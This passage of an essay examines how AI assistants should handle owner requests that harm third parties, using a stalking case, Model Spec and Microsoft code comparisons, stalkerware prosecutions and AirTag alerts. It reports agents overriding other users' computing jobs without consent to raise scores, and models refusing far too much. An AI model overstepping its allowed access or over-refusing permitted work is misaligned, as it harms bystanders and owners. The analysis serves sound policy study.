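The computing-budget scenarios give a reason to distrust total scores, which can rise because agents override individuals. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without those users' agreement between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher overall. Another AI model judged whether there had been agreement, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against human ones.

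The people most like Mara are the clinic's routine patients, who didn't ask for anything but whom an agent may have to move to fit in somebody urgent. The scoring protected them by counting an urgent booking as a success only if the agent also rebooked the patient it had displaced. Rebooking is a minimum protection for the bystander, and it works because a new appointment makes up for most of what the patient lost. It's hard to think of anything Tom's assistant could offer Mara to make up for a year of following her.

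The study is relevant to Mara's case only in that it gives her some reason to want her refusal where Tom's assistant will read it, since agents seldom honoured requests they hadn't seen. Even then, she couldn't rely on the assistant to honour it, because agents failed to honour 32% to 44% of the requests they had seen.

### A missing child, a debtor and a minister

Side constraints and the consent gate protect Mara however much Tom wants to find her, but they give bad answers to some other owners. Consider three:

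- A mother's nine-year-old hasn't come home from school, and she asks her assistant where his tablet is.
- A landlord wants the new address of a lodger who left owing £2,000, so that he can sue.
- A reporter wants to establish where a government minister spent a weekend that a building firm says it paid for.

| Rule | Child | Lodger | Minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner only, within the law | helps | helps | helps |
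| Equal-weight sum | helps | refuses if the lodger is poorer | refuses unless readers count |
| Side constraint | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Consent gate | refuses | refuses | refuses |

The owner-only rule, which is the worst for Mara, does best on these three searches, all of which the table assumes are lawful. The equal-weight sum supports finding the child but does less well on the other two. Paying the debt only moves £2,000 from the lodger to the landlord, and if the lodger is poorer, he probably loses more than the landlord gains. In the minister's case, the reporter might gain 20 from the story while the minister loses 200. Counting the story's readers, say a million of them at 0.001 each, raises the total to +820. But then we also have to count the million fans who want to know where a singer sleeps.

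The child's case calls for an exception to the side constraint. The exception should apply only when finding someone is good for the person found, because if the owner's benefit could trigger it, Tom would qualify by being obsessed enough. Under this rule, the mother qualifies and Tom's 50 is irrelevant. The constraint is still a side constraint because no benefit to the owner can outweigh it.

But Tom sincerely believes that checking on Mara each night is good for her. So the exception has to depend on something other than the owner's belief, such as whether the missing person is a child in the owner's care. If an adult goes missing, the assistant could help the owner report it to the police, who can check that the person is safe without telling the owner where she is.

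Constraints are also awkward when the assistant isn't sure whether a request falls under one. People who ask for an old friend's address usually want to send something like a wedding invitation. But suppose that in 1 case out of 100, the friend is hiding from the person asking. If the constraint covers any risk at all, nobody gets an address. If it ignores risks as low as 1%, then after 69 such requests the chance that the assistant has exposed at least one person in hiding is

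$$1 - 0.99^{69} \approx 0.50$$

The developer has to set a threshold, which means comparing the harm to targets with the inconvenience to owners. That brings back some of the weighing that constraints were supposed to avoid. But the developer does it once for a whole class of requests, so Tom can't change the answer by wanting the address more.

A flat ban on telling people where others are would also stop a couple from sharing their locations on a hike. Requiring the target's consent would solve that, but it would also give the target a veto, which is right for Mara but far too generous to the lodger and the minister. The gate needs to allow some uses that the target isn't entitled to refuse. The landlord and the reporter both have reasons beyond their own wishes, because a court can check the debt and a minister answers to the public. Those reasons justify telling them only part of what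 they might like to know. The landlord needs an address for legal papers but not a list of pubs the lodger goes to, and the reporter needs to know about the minister's weekend but not where his daughter goes to school.

Tom could use either reason as a pretext. Mara may owe him £20 from a holiday, and anyone with a blog can call himself a reporter. For a debt claim, it would help to send the address to a court or solicitor instead of Tom, where the procedure allows that. For journalism, the target's role is a better guide than the owner's job, because Mara holds no public office even if Tom calls himself a reporter.

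Taken literally, the consent gate stops people from asking for consent. If Tom wonders whether an old school friend would like to hear from him, he has to contact her to find out. A workable gate would allow one ordinary approach to someone who hasn't refused and would treat a refusal as final, so it would rule out another approach to Mara, who has already refused.

### Declining without turning on the owner

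Under the asymmetric rule, an assistant that has decided a request goes too far may not do anything for the target's sake that takes $t$ below 0. If it declines to write the report, $t$ is 0. Tom is 10 worse off than if the assistant had obeyed, but no worse off than if he had no assistant. Telling Mara about the report, feeding Tom false locations or deleting his album would take $t$ below 0.

One reason for this is that wrongly acting against an owner does much more harm than wrongly refusing to help him. If the assistant wrongly refuses to look up a wedding guest's address, its owner loses ten minutes. If it wrongly tells the guest that the owner is stalking her, he may lose a friend or find the police at his door. Another reason is that a company has much more power over millions of people if its assistants may act against their owners than if they may only refuse.

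But an AI that refused everything would satisfy this rule, and PrincipalBench found several models that already refuse far too much. So the assistant needs another rule for deciding which requests to refuse. A side constraint fits well because it limits only what the assistant does. If the developer instead gave the assistant the goal of reducing the number of people being followed, it would have a reason to interfere with Tom's other apps.

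The line between declining to help an owner and acting against them isn't always obvious. If the assistant has kept a file on Mara for a year, it can stop updating it, but deleting it would be acting against Tom. If it is halfway through ending the lease on the flat Tom and Mara shared, stopping might cost him the deposit and leave him worse off than if he had never asked for help. In that case, it should hand the job back at a point where he can finish it himself.

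Refusing to lie also counts as declining. If Mara writes to ask whether Tom has moved to her street, the assistant can refuse to say he hasn't, but under this rule it can't volunteer that he has. The asymmetric rule is worst for Mara here, because Tom loses the assistant's help but may be able to follow her without it.

### The four-way relation

The division into AI assistant, user, developer and society comes from Google DeepMind's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). On this account, an assistant is misaligned if it favours one of these parties too much at the expense of another, for example by manipulating a user to serve the developer's goals. That report recommends that developers not focus on users' preferences or intentions alone, which rules out an assistant that serves only its owner.

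It also suggests that an intuitive sense of proportion is often enough to tell when an assistant has gone wrong. This is like a weighted sum without stated weights, and it may work better than one with them. Most people would probably find it disproportionate to follow someone for a year to satisfy an ex's curiosity, even if they accepted 10 and 8 as fair estimates.

Intuition may be less reliable if Mara counts only as part of "society". Her loss of 8, spread over a country of 60 million people, is about a ten-millionth of a unit per person.

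### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec of 29 October 2026 is more concrete. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Two of the Spec's five values cover people in Mara's position. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. Mara's fear is foreseeable, at least once the assistant has read her email asking Tom to stop.

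Neither value has a numerical weight. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. So the Spec is closest to side constraints, with a good deal of obedience within them, and much depends on whether following Mara breaches a firm limit.

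The strictest limits cover only harms more severe than the one Mara faces. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) ruled out using its models for "critical and high severity harms", such as crimes against humanity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found these red lines unchanged. But the new edition puts more emphasis, at the root level that users can't override, on not exposing private personal information or breaking the law. Mowshowitz thinks this change is for the worse because the text now puts less emphasis on physical harm. It is probably an improvement for Mara, though it isn't clear that a file built from race results and a staff page exposes anything private, since each item is public.

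OpenAI also moved the instruction to control and communicate side effects from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. This change may work against Mara. Tom doesn't want to frighten her, so her fear is arguably a side effect of what he does want, and he might tell the assistant to accept it. The change may matter little in practice, because the limits on harm and private information still apply.

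The Spec also borrows Nissenbaum's phrase "contextual integrity". KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes the Spec's example, in which a user once told the model that she was pregnant and the model must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues. In that example, the user is the person who needs protecting. Only Tom will read his report, so an assistant that checked only who would read its output would find nothing wrong. The same section's principle that the model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available" fits Mara's case better. KIberblick advises companies to keep other people's personal data out of an assistant's memory altogether.

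If Tom wants to send Mara an angry email, the model can point out consequences he has overlooked and help him reconsider. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what he would eventually decide as his actual decision. This respects Tom, and it may spare Mara some emails, though not the ones he still wants to send after reconsidering.

Mowshowitz mainly complains that many examples in the new edition have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't show what the model should do in hard cases. OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck. A calm, affectionate user's request for lawful nightly reports on an ex would be a good case to send in. OpenAI's answer would still describe only its aims, since it admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

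OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, also apply to Tom. They warn users that the company's rules don't replace their legal and ethical obligations, and that they can lose access for breaking the rules. The threat of losing access might deter an owner who relies on the assistant for everything else, but it can't do much for Mara unless OpenAI notices what Tom is doing.

### Microsoft's draft code

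Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is a 37-page draft centred on human control of AI. Microsoft published it on 14 September 2026 to guide the models it develops from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for those models (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

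Human control doesn't settle a conflict between two humans. An assistant that Tom fully controls, and can correct or switch off at any moment, could still follow Mara on his behalf. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, describes putting people first as the core of the draft, but that principle doesn't settle the conflict either, because Tom and Mara are both people.

THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. OpenAI's new Model Spec similarly bars its models from getting around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly. If a rule against following people were already in place, the draft's requirement would help Mara. An assistant that may not tell Tom where she is would also have to refuse to work it out from her sister's calendar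 or to pass the job to another company's agent that has no such rule.

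## Telling purposes apart: what stalkerware shows

Most of these rules depend on distinguishing between a mother looking for her son and Tom looking for Mara. US regulators and prosecutors have had to make a similar distinction for stalkerware, software that someone installs on another person's phone or computer to secretly monitor that person.

The buyer tends to be someone the target knows, because installing the software usually requires physical access to her phone. *Comparing User Perceptions of Anti Stalkerware Apps with the Technical Reality* (2022) summarises research on online forums about infidelity, where people who spied on their partners said they suspected cheating. They wanted to collect evidence, understand their partners' behaviour and control it.

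Stalkerware gives the buyer ongoing reports on the target's life. The SpyFone apps reported the target's photos, text messages, web history and movements, and one of them could also take pictures, turn on the microphone and record calls. The apps could also send text messages that seemed to come from the phone's owner.

Couples and parents can get much of this data openly, but stalkerware collects it without the target's knowledge. If she knew, she could delete the app, leave her phone at home or write her messages somewhere else. The app is made only for the buyer, even though all its data comes from her.

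### Apps with two uses

Much of the software that people use to spy on a partner is dual-use, meaning that it has a legitimate purpose, such as finding a stolen phone or keeping track of a child, but can also monitor someone without consent. Chatterjee and colleagues made the first in-depth study of software used to spy on partners in *The Spyware Used in Intimate Partner Violence* (2018). According to the abstract on a University of Maryland page, they searched the web and app stores automatically, then used machine learning to find and label apps that could be dangerous in an abusive relationship. They identified several hundred, of which dozens were overt spyware and most were dual-use.

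That count measures what the apps can do, not how often people abuse them. A child-safety app might have thousands of satisfied families for every stalker who uses it. Still, removing every overt spying tool from an app store would leave most of the listed apps available. *A Global Survey of Android Dual-Use Applications Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (Almansoori, Gallardo and colleagues, 2022) points out that stores like Google Play offer these apps freely because they have legitimate uses, such as locating children.

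Sellers of physical devices can be more open about spying. *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (Khandkar, Turk and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey by Ceccio and colleagues, which found over 2,000 devices at online retailers that a person could use to spy on a partner. Sellers explicitly advertised many of them for this use. The paper also cites other research that found people on infidelity forums discussing shared accounts and home routers, which a household may already have.

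It's hard to say how many people are targets, because they can't report software they haven't noticed. The earlier figure of 85% of US shelters comes from a 2014 survey of only 72 shelters (Slaughter, 2019, *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Rebecca K. Slaughter*). The Record's *Stalkerware operator pleads guilty in rare prosecution* cites a more recent report that found 17 stalkerware products on the market in 2025, down from 20 in 2021. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who worked on the report, thinks the market is shrinking. But the number of targets could have grown if the remaining 17 products sold better.

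### Retina-X and SpyFone

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, brought its first case against stalking apps in October 2019. The case was against Retina-X Studios, which had sold more than 15,000 subscriptions to three such apps before it stopped in 2018. Retina-X marketed one for monitoring employees and children and the other two for monitoring children, so the marketing alone would not have shown that they were stalking apps.

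The apps showed an icon on the phone by default, but Retina-X told buyers how to remove it. The company also did not check that buyers were monitoring a child or an employee. The director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau accepted that "there may be legitimate reasons to track a phone", but said these apps were "uniquely suited to illegal and dangerous uses".

The settlement required Retina-X to delete the data it had collected, and allowed it to sell monitoring apps in future only if buyers stated that they were monitoring their child, an employee, or another adult who had agreed in writing. The app would also have to show an icon with its name, which only a parent or guardian could remove, and only from their minor child's phone.

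SpyFone fared worse. In September 2021 the FTC (2021) announced its first ban of this kind, barring the company and its chief executive, Scott Zuckerman, from offering, promoting or selling any surveillance product. SpyFone had given buyers instructions for hiding its software. In the monitored phone's settings, the software appeared only as "System Service", a name the FTC later said the company had chosen to "be more stealthy".

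SpyFone also had to notify the owners of the monitored phones that someone might have been watching them. This helps targets more directly than a ban does, but acting on the notice can be risky. Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* that a target who resets her device or changes a password may alert her abuser or destroy evidence.

In June 2025 Zuckerman asked the FTC to lift the order or exempt his new businesses from its security and reporting requirements. He argued that the order no longer served a purpose because SpyFone had closed, and that complying with it was a burden. Of the 27 public comments, about 21 opposed him. Two of the six in favour came from close friends, and he wrote another himself.

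The commissioners rejected the petition 2 to 0 in December 2025, according to the FTC. They reasoned that the ban was meant to close SpyFone, so the closure couldn't be a reason to lift the ban. Zuckerman had sworn that his new ventures had no connection to data collection. The FTC replied that the security requirements would cost him very little if that were true, and that he needed them if it weren't. Outside assessments had shown that his businesses collected significant amounts of personal information, and he had already failed to comply with the order for periods of time.

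### The founder of pcTattletale

Bryan Fleming ran pcTattletale, a Michigan company whose software recorded video of everything that happened on a target's screen and let the buyer watch it from elsewhere. He was open about having customers other than parents and employers. In a YouTube video, he recommended the software to people worried about a dishonest spouse and promised that "they won't be able to see it".

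Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, began looking into pcTattletale and more than 100 other stalkerware websites in June 2021. That November, an agent posed as a marketer who wanted to promote the product. Fleming sent him banners, including one that called pcTattletale the "#1 catch a cheater spy app". The agent then posed as a woman who wanted to install the software on her boyfriend's phone, and Fleming offered to help. Investigators also found emails between Fleming and a customer who was worried that the purchase would show up on her boyfriend's card statement. Fleming had told her that it could appear as a "generic computer scan".

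Fleming pleaded guilty in January 2026. On 3 April the judge fined him $5,000 and gave him no prison time beyond the one day he had already served, as Smalley reported in *First stalkerware maker prosecuted since 2014 receives no jail time*. CyberScoop's *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes fine, supervised release* adds that he received supervised release. The previous conviction, in 2014, was of the maker of the app StealthGenie, who paid $500,000 and didn't go to prison either.

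The undercover agent had paid $99.99 for a subscription covering three devices, so the fine equals the price of about 50 subscriptions. Fleming also forfeits the assets connected to the crime. A fine this small seems unlikely to deter a profitable seller, though a criminal record and the risk of arrest may. The Record quotes Galperin as expecting a chilling effect on American sellers, but many other sellers operate from countries that US authorities can't reach.

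heise online's *Stalkerware sales treated lightly by US court* suggests one possible reason for the light sentence, which is that no victim submitted a statement about how the crime had affected them. The court file doesn't show how hard the authorities had tried to notify them. If the software worked as Fleming promised, many of them never learned that they were victims, so its concealment may have protected him in court as well.

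### What "primarily useful" means

Fleming pleaded guilty under section 2512 of the federal criminal code. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* makes it a crime, with some exceptions for phone companies and governments, to make, sell or possess a device if:

1. its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications,
2. the person knows this or has reason to know it, and
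3. the person knows or has reason to know that the device has travelled or will travel across state or national borders.

The maximum sentence is five years. Fleming's lawyer told the court that Fleming learned stalkerware was illegal only when he was arrested, but the law requires only that he knew, or had reason to know, what the product was mainly useful for.

Congress wrote this law in 1968 with bugging equipment in mind. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Scope of 18 U.S.C § 2512 Prohibitions* lists some of the devices that legislators meant to cover, such as a transmitter in a martini olive and microphones disguised as cuff links or staplers. Legislators exempted the directional microphones that broadcasters ordinarily use at sports events. Both kinds can pick up a private conversation, but hardly anyone needs a disguised microphone to broadcast a game.

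The test applies to buyers too. In *California Resident Pleaded Guilty To Wiretapping Law Enforcement Communications And Others*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California describes a woman who had installed several spy programs on other people's phones. She admitted possessing the programs knowing they were primarily useful for secret interception.

The law separately bans advertising any device, however innocent, for secret interception. The U.S. Department of Justice notes that this ban applies even if the advertised recording would itself be legal because one person in the conversation had agreed to it. So a company can break the law by advertising an ordinary recorder as a way to catch a cheating husband.

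A dual-use app with careful advertising probably passes both tests. The tests also concern communications, so they might not cover an evening report on where Mara has been, especially one that an assistant pieced together from Tom's own calendar and photos.

### A second set of watchers

Hackers also obtained data collected by all three companies. One hacker broke into Retina-X in 2017, accessed text messages, locations, contacts and photos from the monitored phones, and erased data from the company's server. Retina-X learned of the breach two months later from a journalist. A year later, a hacker broke in again and erased the photos in its cloud storage. According to Vice's *FTC Bans RetinaX from Selling Stalkerware*, the hacker behind the breach reminded customers that they were trusting a company to hold the data, and told the people those customers had spied on that he was sorry.

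SpyFone lost the data of about 2,200 people in August 2018, including photos and audio recordings. It promised buyers that it would investigate with an outside security firm and the police, but the FTC alleged that it did neither. Outsiders could see pcTattletale's screenshots online in 2021 and again in 2024, when an intruder counted 138,000 customers and over 300 million stored screenshots. (Fleming told the court that he had gained only about 1,200 customers a year.)

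These companies may be less secure than average, since a leak can bring a company to the authorities' attention. But CyberScoop reports that researchers have often found stalkerware failing to protect the data it collects. Retina-X was also hacked twice in about a year, which makes the 2% annual risk in the earlier example look low.

The target was also less able than the buyer to guard against a leak. The buyer chose the company and could have asked about its security, while the target didn't know the file existed and so couldn't ask anyone to protect or delete it. A large AI developer presumably has much better security than SpyFone did, and much of Tom's material on Mara is already in his account. But if his assistant sorts it into a dated record of her movements, anyone who steals his password gets that record too.

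### Parents and employers

Sellers of monitoring software can correctly reply that parents and employers have lawful reasons to monitor people, and the settlement with Retina-X allows for both. A general ban on monitoring apps would take a useful tool away from parents whose nine-year-old walks home alone.

But a lawful use rarely needs the features that made these apps stalkerware. Retina-X's buyers often had to bypass restrictions built into the phone before they could install its apps. FTC staff, explaining the case, asked why parents or employers would do that when other monitoring apps didn't require it. One could ask the same about the hidden icon. An employer who owns the phone can tell staff about the monitoring app and forbid them to remove it, and a parent can do much the same with a young child. Both can monitor openly because they have some authority over the person. Tom has no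 authority over Mara, and his report depends on her not knowing about it.

The argument has exceptions. A father who suspects that an adult stranger is grooming his daughter may fear that she will switch to a friend's phone if she sees the app's icon. The Retina-X settlement allows for this by letting parents remove the icon from a minor child's phone. An employer who suspects an employee of stealing gets no such exception and would have to investigate some other way. This difference seems about right, since the employee is an adult and the employer can go to the police.

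Of the settlement's two main safeguards, the icon is stronger than the buyer's statement about whom he is monitoring. A stalker can lie in that statement, and pcTattletale promoted its software for spying on partners on the same website where it warned customers not to use it illegally. The icon alerts the target even if the buyer lied.

Monitoring can still do harm when the partner knows about it. Some of the people on the infidelity forums wanted to control their partners, and a partner who knows about the app may be easier to control, because she will hesitate to visit a friend. Monitoring can then be part of coercive control, in which one person dominates another through monitoring, isolation and threats. So an owner's wish to hide the monitoring is evidence against him, but his willingness to do it openly is much weaker evidence in his favour.

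### The same three signs in a general assistant

The authorities in these cases inferred purpose from how the seller designed and marketed the product and whether it hid itself from the target. A general assistant provides much less evidence of purpose.

| | pcTattletale | An open child-safety app | A general assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | records another person's screen | shows parents where a child is | handles email, photos, travel and code |
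| Marketing | catching a cheating partner | keeping children safe | saving its owner time |
| Hidden from the target? | yes | no | often, without anyone arranging it |

**Design.** An assistant that can search a photo library, read a calendar and send a summary every evening is primarily useful for ordinary chores, so it is more like the sports microphone than the martini olive. But it could still do much of what people paid Fleming for. If it can also write software, it could produce a monitoring program for a single owner, which would not be sold in shops or included in researchers' counts. The U.S. Department of Justice reads "device" as including a set of parts that can readily be assembled into a bug, if the parts were designed or intended for that. Such a program might well qualify, but it's less clear that the assistant would.

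A developer can apply the test to the task instead of the tool. A nightly report on an ex's movements is primarily useful for following her, even though the software that writes it is mostly for booking flights. The same is true of getting past the lock on somebody else's phone. The FTC has already told companies that they can't require buyers to defeat a phone's protections and then claim not to know how those buyers use the product. But the test can't settle the purpose of a single address or photo search, because either has too many uses.

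An owner can ask an assistant to spy, so nobody has to advertise it for spying. This makes the seller's marketing useless as a sign of purpose, but the owner's words may be a better one. An app seller often sees only a payment, while an assistant receives something like the emails in Fleming's inbox with every request. It may also have read Mara's message asking Tom to stop.

There is some evidence that people reveal their purpose when they write at length. Tabassum and colleagues collected posts from a Reddit forum about stalking, most of them by victims seeking help. Two researchers independently judged whether each of 132 posts came from a victim or from someone with abusive intent, and they agreed almost perfectly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A language model given the same task scored 0.96 out of 1 on another 100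 posts, on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The model attributed 242 of the questions about technology in the whole collection to people with abusive intent and 2,797 to victims.

These results probably overstate how well an assistant could tell purposes apart. People explained their situation in the posts, whereas a request to an assistant may be a single line. Those with abusive intent were also candid enough for others to recognise them, and the researchers could not check a convincing liar's story against the target's. If an assistant refused whenever a story sounded suspicious, owners would learn to leave the story out.

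**Concealment.** If Tom tells his assistant to make sure that Mara never finds out, he gives it much the same sign that the hidden icon gave the FTC. To see how much this is worth, suppose that 10,000 owners ask for regular reports on where another person is, and that 100 of them mean to stalk or control that person. Suppose also that 80 of those 100 ask for secrecy, compared with 200 of the other 9,900. (All these numbers are invented.) The chance that an owner who asks for secrecy has a bad purpose is then

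$$\frac{80}{80 + 200} \approx 0.29$$

That is 29 times the chance for the whole group, but most of the people who ask for secrecy still mean no harm. An assistant that accused them all would be wrong about 200 people. If it only declined to monitor secretly, it would stop 80 of the 100 and inconvenience about 2% of everyone else. Some of that 2% could accept open monitoring. A woman who wants to know whether a violent ex is nearby couldn't, because telling him would endanger her. The assistant needs another way to help her, such as helping her contact the police or apply for a court order.

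But Tom seldom has to ask for secrecy. Fleming's customers needed him to hide the software because it was on the target's phone, where she might find it. Tom's assistant can work entirely from his accounts, so nothing appears on Mara's screen. If secrecy is automatic, perhaps only 5 of the 100 will mention it, and the other 95 will look like the mother and the hiker.

An assistant could instead consider whether the task would still help its owner if the target knew about it. The mother would be delighted if her son knew she was looking for him, whereas Tom's report would lose most of its value because Mara would change her routine. But the assistant would be guessing at Mara's reaction. A developer could get firmer evidence by having the assistant, by default, tell a person when it starts reporting regularly on where she is. Tom would then have to ask for secrecy or give up the report.

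## Telling the person tracked: what AirTags show

Makers of Bluetooth tracking tags have already tried telling people when a tag is reporting their location. The best-known tag, Apple's AirTag, costs $29 and is about the size of an American quarter. Owners attach AirTags to keys or suitcases so they can find them with a phone. But someone can also hide one under another person's car to track the driver, so iPhones warn people who seem to be travelling with a stranger's AirTag.

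### How a finding network works

An AirTag has no satellite receiver and no internet connection. It relies on strangers' phones, which together form a finding network. Eldridge, Beck and colleagues (2024), in *Abuse-Resistant Location Tracking*, describe how it works:

1. The tag broadcasts a short Bluetooth message every couple of seconds. The message contains an identifier that doubles as an encryption key. Anyone can lock a message with this key, but only the tag's owner can unlock it.
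2. A passing phone picks up the broadcast, locks its own GPS position with the key and uploads the result to Apple.
3. The owner's phone works out which identifiers the tag has been using, downloads the matching reports and unlocks them.

The passer-by notices nothing, and Apple can't read the positions. *Who Can Find My Devices?* (Heinrich, Stute and colleagues, 2021) lists the network's privacy goals as keeping finders anonymous, making owners' devices untrackable and keeping location reports confidential. These goals protect the people who own the tags and the phones, but not a woman who has someone else's tag in her car.

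Protecting a tag's owner from being tracked makes it harder to warn Mara. If a tag always broadcast the same identifier, a shopping centre with receivers at its entrances could follow the owner around, so tags keep changing it. But a hidden tag that changes its identifier every few minutes looks to Mara's phone like many different tags going past. To detect that one tag has been with her all afternoon, her phone has to link the broadcasts, which the changes are meant to prevent.

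As a compromise, Apple has each AirTag change its identifier every 15 minutes when its owner's phone is nearby, but only once every 24 hours when it isn't. A tag away from its owner sends the same identifier about 43,200 times before changing it, which gives both Mara's phone and the shopping centre plenty of chances to recognise it. Eldridge and colleagues say that many honest users routinely carry tags in this state, partly because people share belongings and an AirTag doesn't pair easily with several owners' phones. For example, a man who borrows his wife's tagged keys is easier to follow for the rest of the day.

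### Alerts, sounds and a standard

Much of what outsiders know about the alerts comes from a lawsuit. In *Hughes et al v. Apple, Inc*, the federal judge Vince Chhabria (2024) summarised the allegations of 38 people who say stalkers followed them with AirTags. He had to treat the allegations as true at that stage, and Apple hasn't had to answer them at a trial.

According to these plaintiffs, an iPhone originally waited 72 hours before warning anyone about an unknown AirTag. Apple now estimates four to eight hours, though some users reported a full day. Eldridge and colleagues put the delay at 15 to 60 minutes, but that is a guess because Apple doesn't publish its method. The tag also chimes after 8 to 24 hours away from its owner. The chime is about as loud as a normal conversation, so it doesn't help much if the tag is on the outside of a car.

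One plaintiff's story shows why a delay of hours in the alert matters. John Kirkman had tried to keep his new address from his estranged wife, whose behaviour frightened him. On a June weekend in 2022 she turned up at the house, banged on the door and stayed for several hours. His first alert appeared the next day, and he took several more days to find the AirTag, which somebody had duct-taped inside his rear bumper. If the drive home takes half an hour, an alert that comes after an hour is too late to keep the address secret and can protect only the places he goes afterwards.

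In the first years, people without Apple devices had even less protection. *AirGuard* (2022) noted that Android had no compatible built-in warning, which left its users "wide open for abuse", and the researchers released a free app to warn them. Apple had its own Android app, Tracker Detect. Top Class Actions (2026) describes an Ohio sheriff, Tonya Harris, who used it to find an AirTag under the carpet on the passenger side of her car. But she had no reason to download the app until she suspected something.

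According to Gurman's *Apple to increase the privacy of AirTags after stalking reports* (2022), Apple announced further privacy changes in February 2022 after several people reported stalking. In May 2024 Apple and Google introduced alerts that let both iPhones and Android phones warn people about unknown tags from any maker that follows the two companies' specification.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has been trying to make this a common standard. Its charter, *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers (dult)*, explains that when each manufacturer has its own safeguard, people have to know about the threat, install several apps and keep checking. With a shared protocol, the phone would do that work.

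There is still no finished standard. In 2026 the IETF listed two of its working group's drafts as expired, including the one on how tags and phones should communicate, which had not been revised since November 2024. IETF drafts lapse after about six months unless renewed, so expiry doesn't necessarily mean the work has been abandoned. Apple and Google renewed their own version in June 2026, and it lapses on 27 December unless they renew it again (Ledvina, Eddinger and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers*). The group has made more progress on describing the danger. Its August 2026 draft, *DULT Threat Model* (Delano, Lowell and Prabhu, 2026), has an author from the National Network to End Domestic Violence. MacRumors' *Apple Faces Dozens of Lawsuits Over AirTag Stalking After Class Action Denied* (2026) quotes internal documents in which Apple admitted that it "should have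 consulted domestic abuse organizations" before shipping the product.

### When the alert doesn't help

An owner who wants to hide a tag can try to silence it. Online sellers offer AirTags without a working speaker. In October 2026, the accessory maker ElevationLab withdrew its AirTag Silencer after critics pointed out that stalkers could use it, as Mendes (2026) reported in *ElevationLab pulls AirTag Silencer after backlash over stalking concerns*. Silencing the tag doesn't stop the alert on the target's phone, but it makes the tag much harder to find.

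The alert has weaknesses. The plaintiffs in Hughes say that it doesn't work if the user has turned off location services, and that Apple doesn't explain this. Another lawsuit, which AppleInsider covered in *AirTag lawsuit challenges how easily tracking alerts can be disabled* (2026), concerns alerts that someone can turn off with the iPhone's passcode, which a partner, unlike a stranger, often knows. An Oregon woman who sued Apple in September 2026 says she never got a warning. Her ex-boyfriend allegedly taped an AirTag under her car, and it was found only when someone inspected the vehicle, according to Sellers (2026), in *Oregon woman sues Apple over 'AirTag stalking claims*.

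People also have to understand the alert and be able to act on it. Hollye Humphreys ignored hers for three days because she had never heard of AirTags. When she made the tag beep, she found it in the back seat and traced it to her ex-husband through the last four digits of his phone number.

Àine O'Neill, an Irish actor in Los Angeles, understood her alert and acted at once, but this helped her little. Her phone showed that the tag's owner could see her home, her workplace and everywhere she had parked. She could hear the tag but couldn't find it, and neither could her roommate or a garage. Apple told her it couldn't disable a tag without physically having it, and the police said they couldn't fully help without it either. The alerts went on for more than a month. She gave up a recurring television role and her visa and moved back to Ireland.

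Without notice, O'Neill would have gone on leading her stalker to her home every night, and Humphreys would never have found her tag. But notice needs to come with a way to stop the tracking. Letting the target switch off the tag from her phone would do this, but it would also make tags useless against thieves, who could switch them off too.

### Counting alarms and reports

People sent Apple over 40,000 reports of stalking in the AirTag's first three years on sale, or about 36 a day, according to the lawsuits that MacRumors describes. A lawyer for the plaintiffs gave a much smaller figure of at least 150 police reports by April 2022, according to IAPP's *Apple faces class-action lawsuit over AirTag privacy concerns* (2024). Eldridge and colleagues say that Apple, Tile and Samsung had together sold more than 100 million tags by 2024, so only a small share of tags leads to a report.

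*Please Unstalk Me* (2024) used data from a detection app with over 200,000 active installations, which sent about 1,400 alarms a day. That works out at

$$\frac{1{,}400}{200{,}000} = 0.7\%$$

or one alarm a day for every 143 installations. But an alarm doesn't mean that there is a stalker. It may come from a colleague's rucksack on a shared commute or from a husband's keys in the car. People who install such an app probably also have more reason than most to worry.

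Reports, by contrast, can undercount stalking. The Oregon woman had nothing to report because her phone didn't alert her, and other people can't report a tag they haven't found. So the alarms overstate stalking among the app's users, while reports to Apple and the police probably miss many cases among everyone else.

### The thief gets the warning too

Suppose a courier hides a tag under the saddle of her bicycle and someone steals the bicycle. The thief's phone detects a tag that is moving with him while its owner is somewhere else. Mara's phone detects the same thing when Tom hides a tag in her car. The radio signal doesn't show who put the tag there or who owns the thing it's attached to, so an alert that warns Mara also warns the thief, who can throw the tag away and keep the bicycle.

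Changing the delay doesn't solve this, because a longer delay helps both the courier find her bicycle and Tom find out where Mara lives. A six-hour delay gives each of them an afternoon, and a ten-minute delay takes away most of that time.

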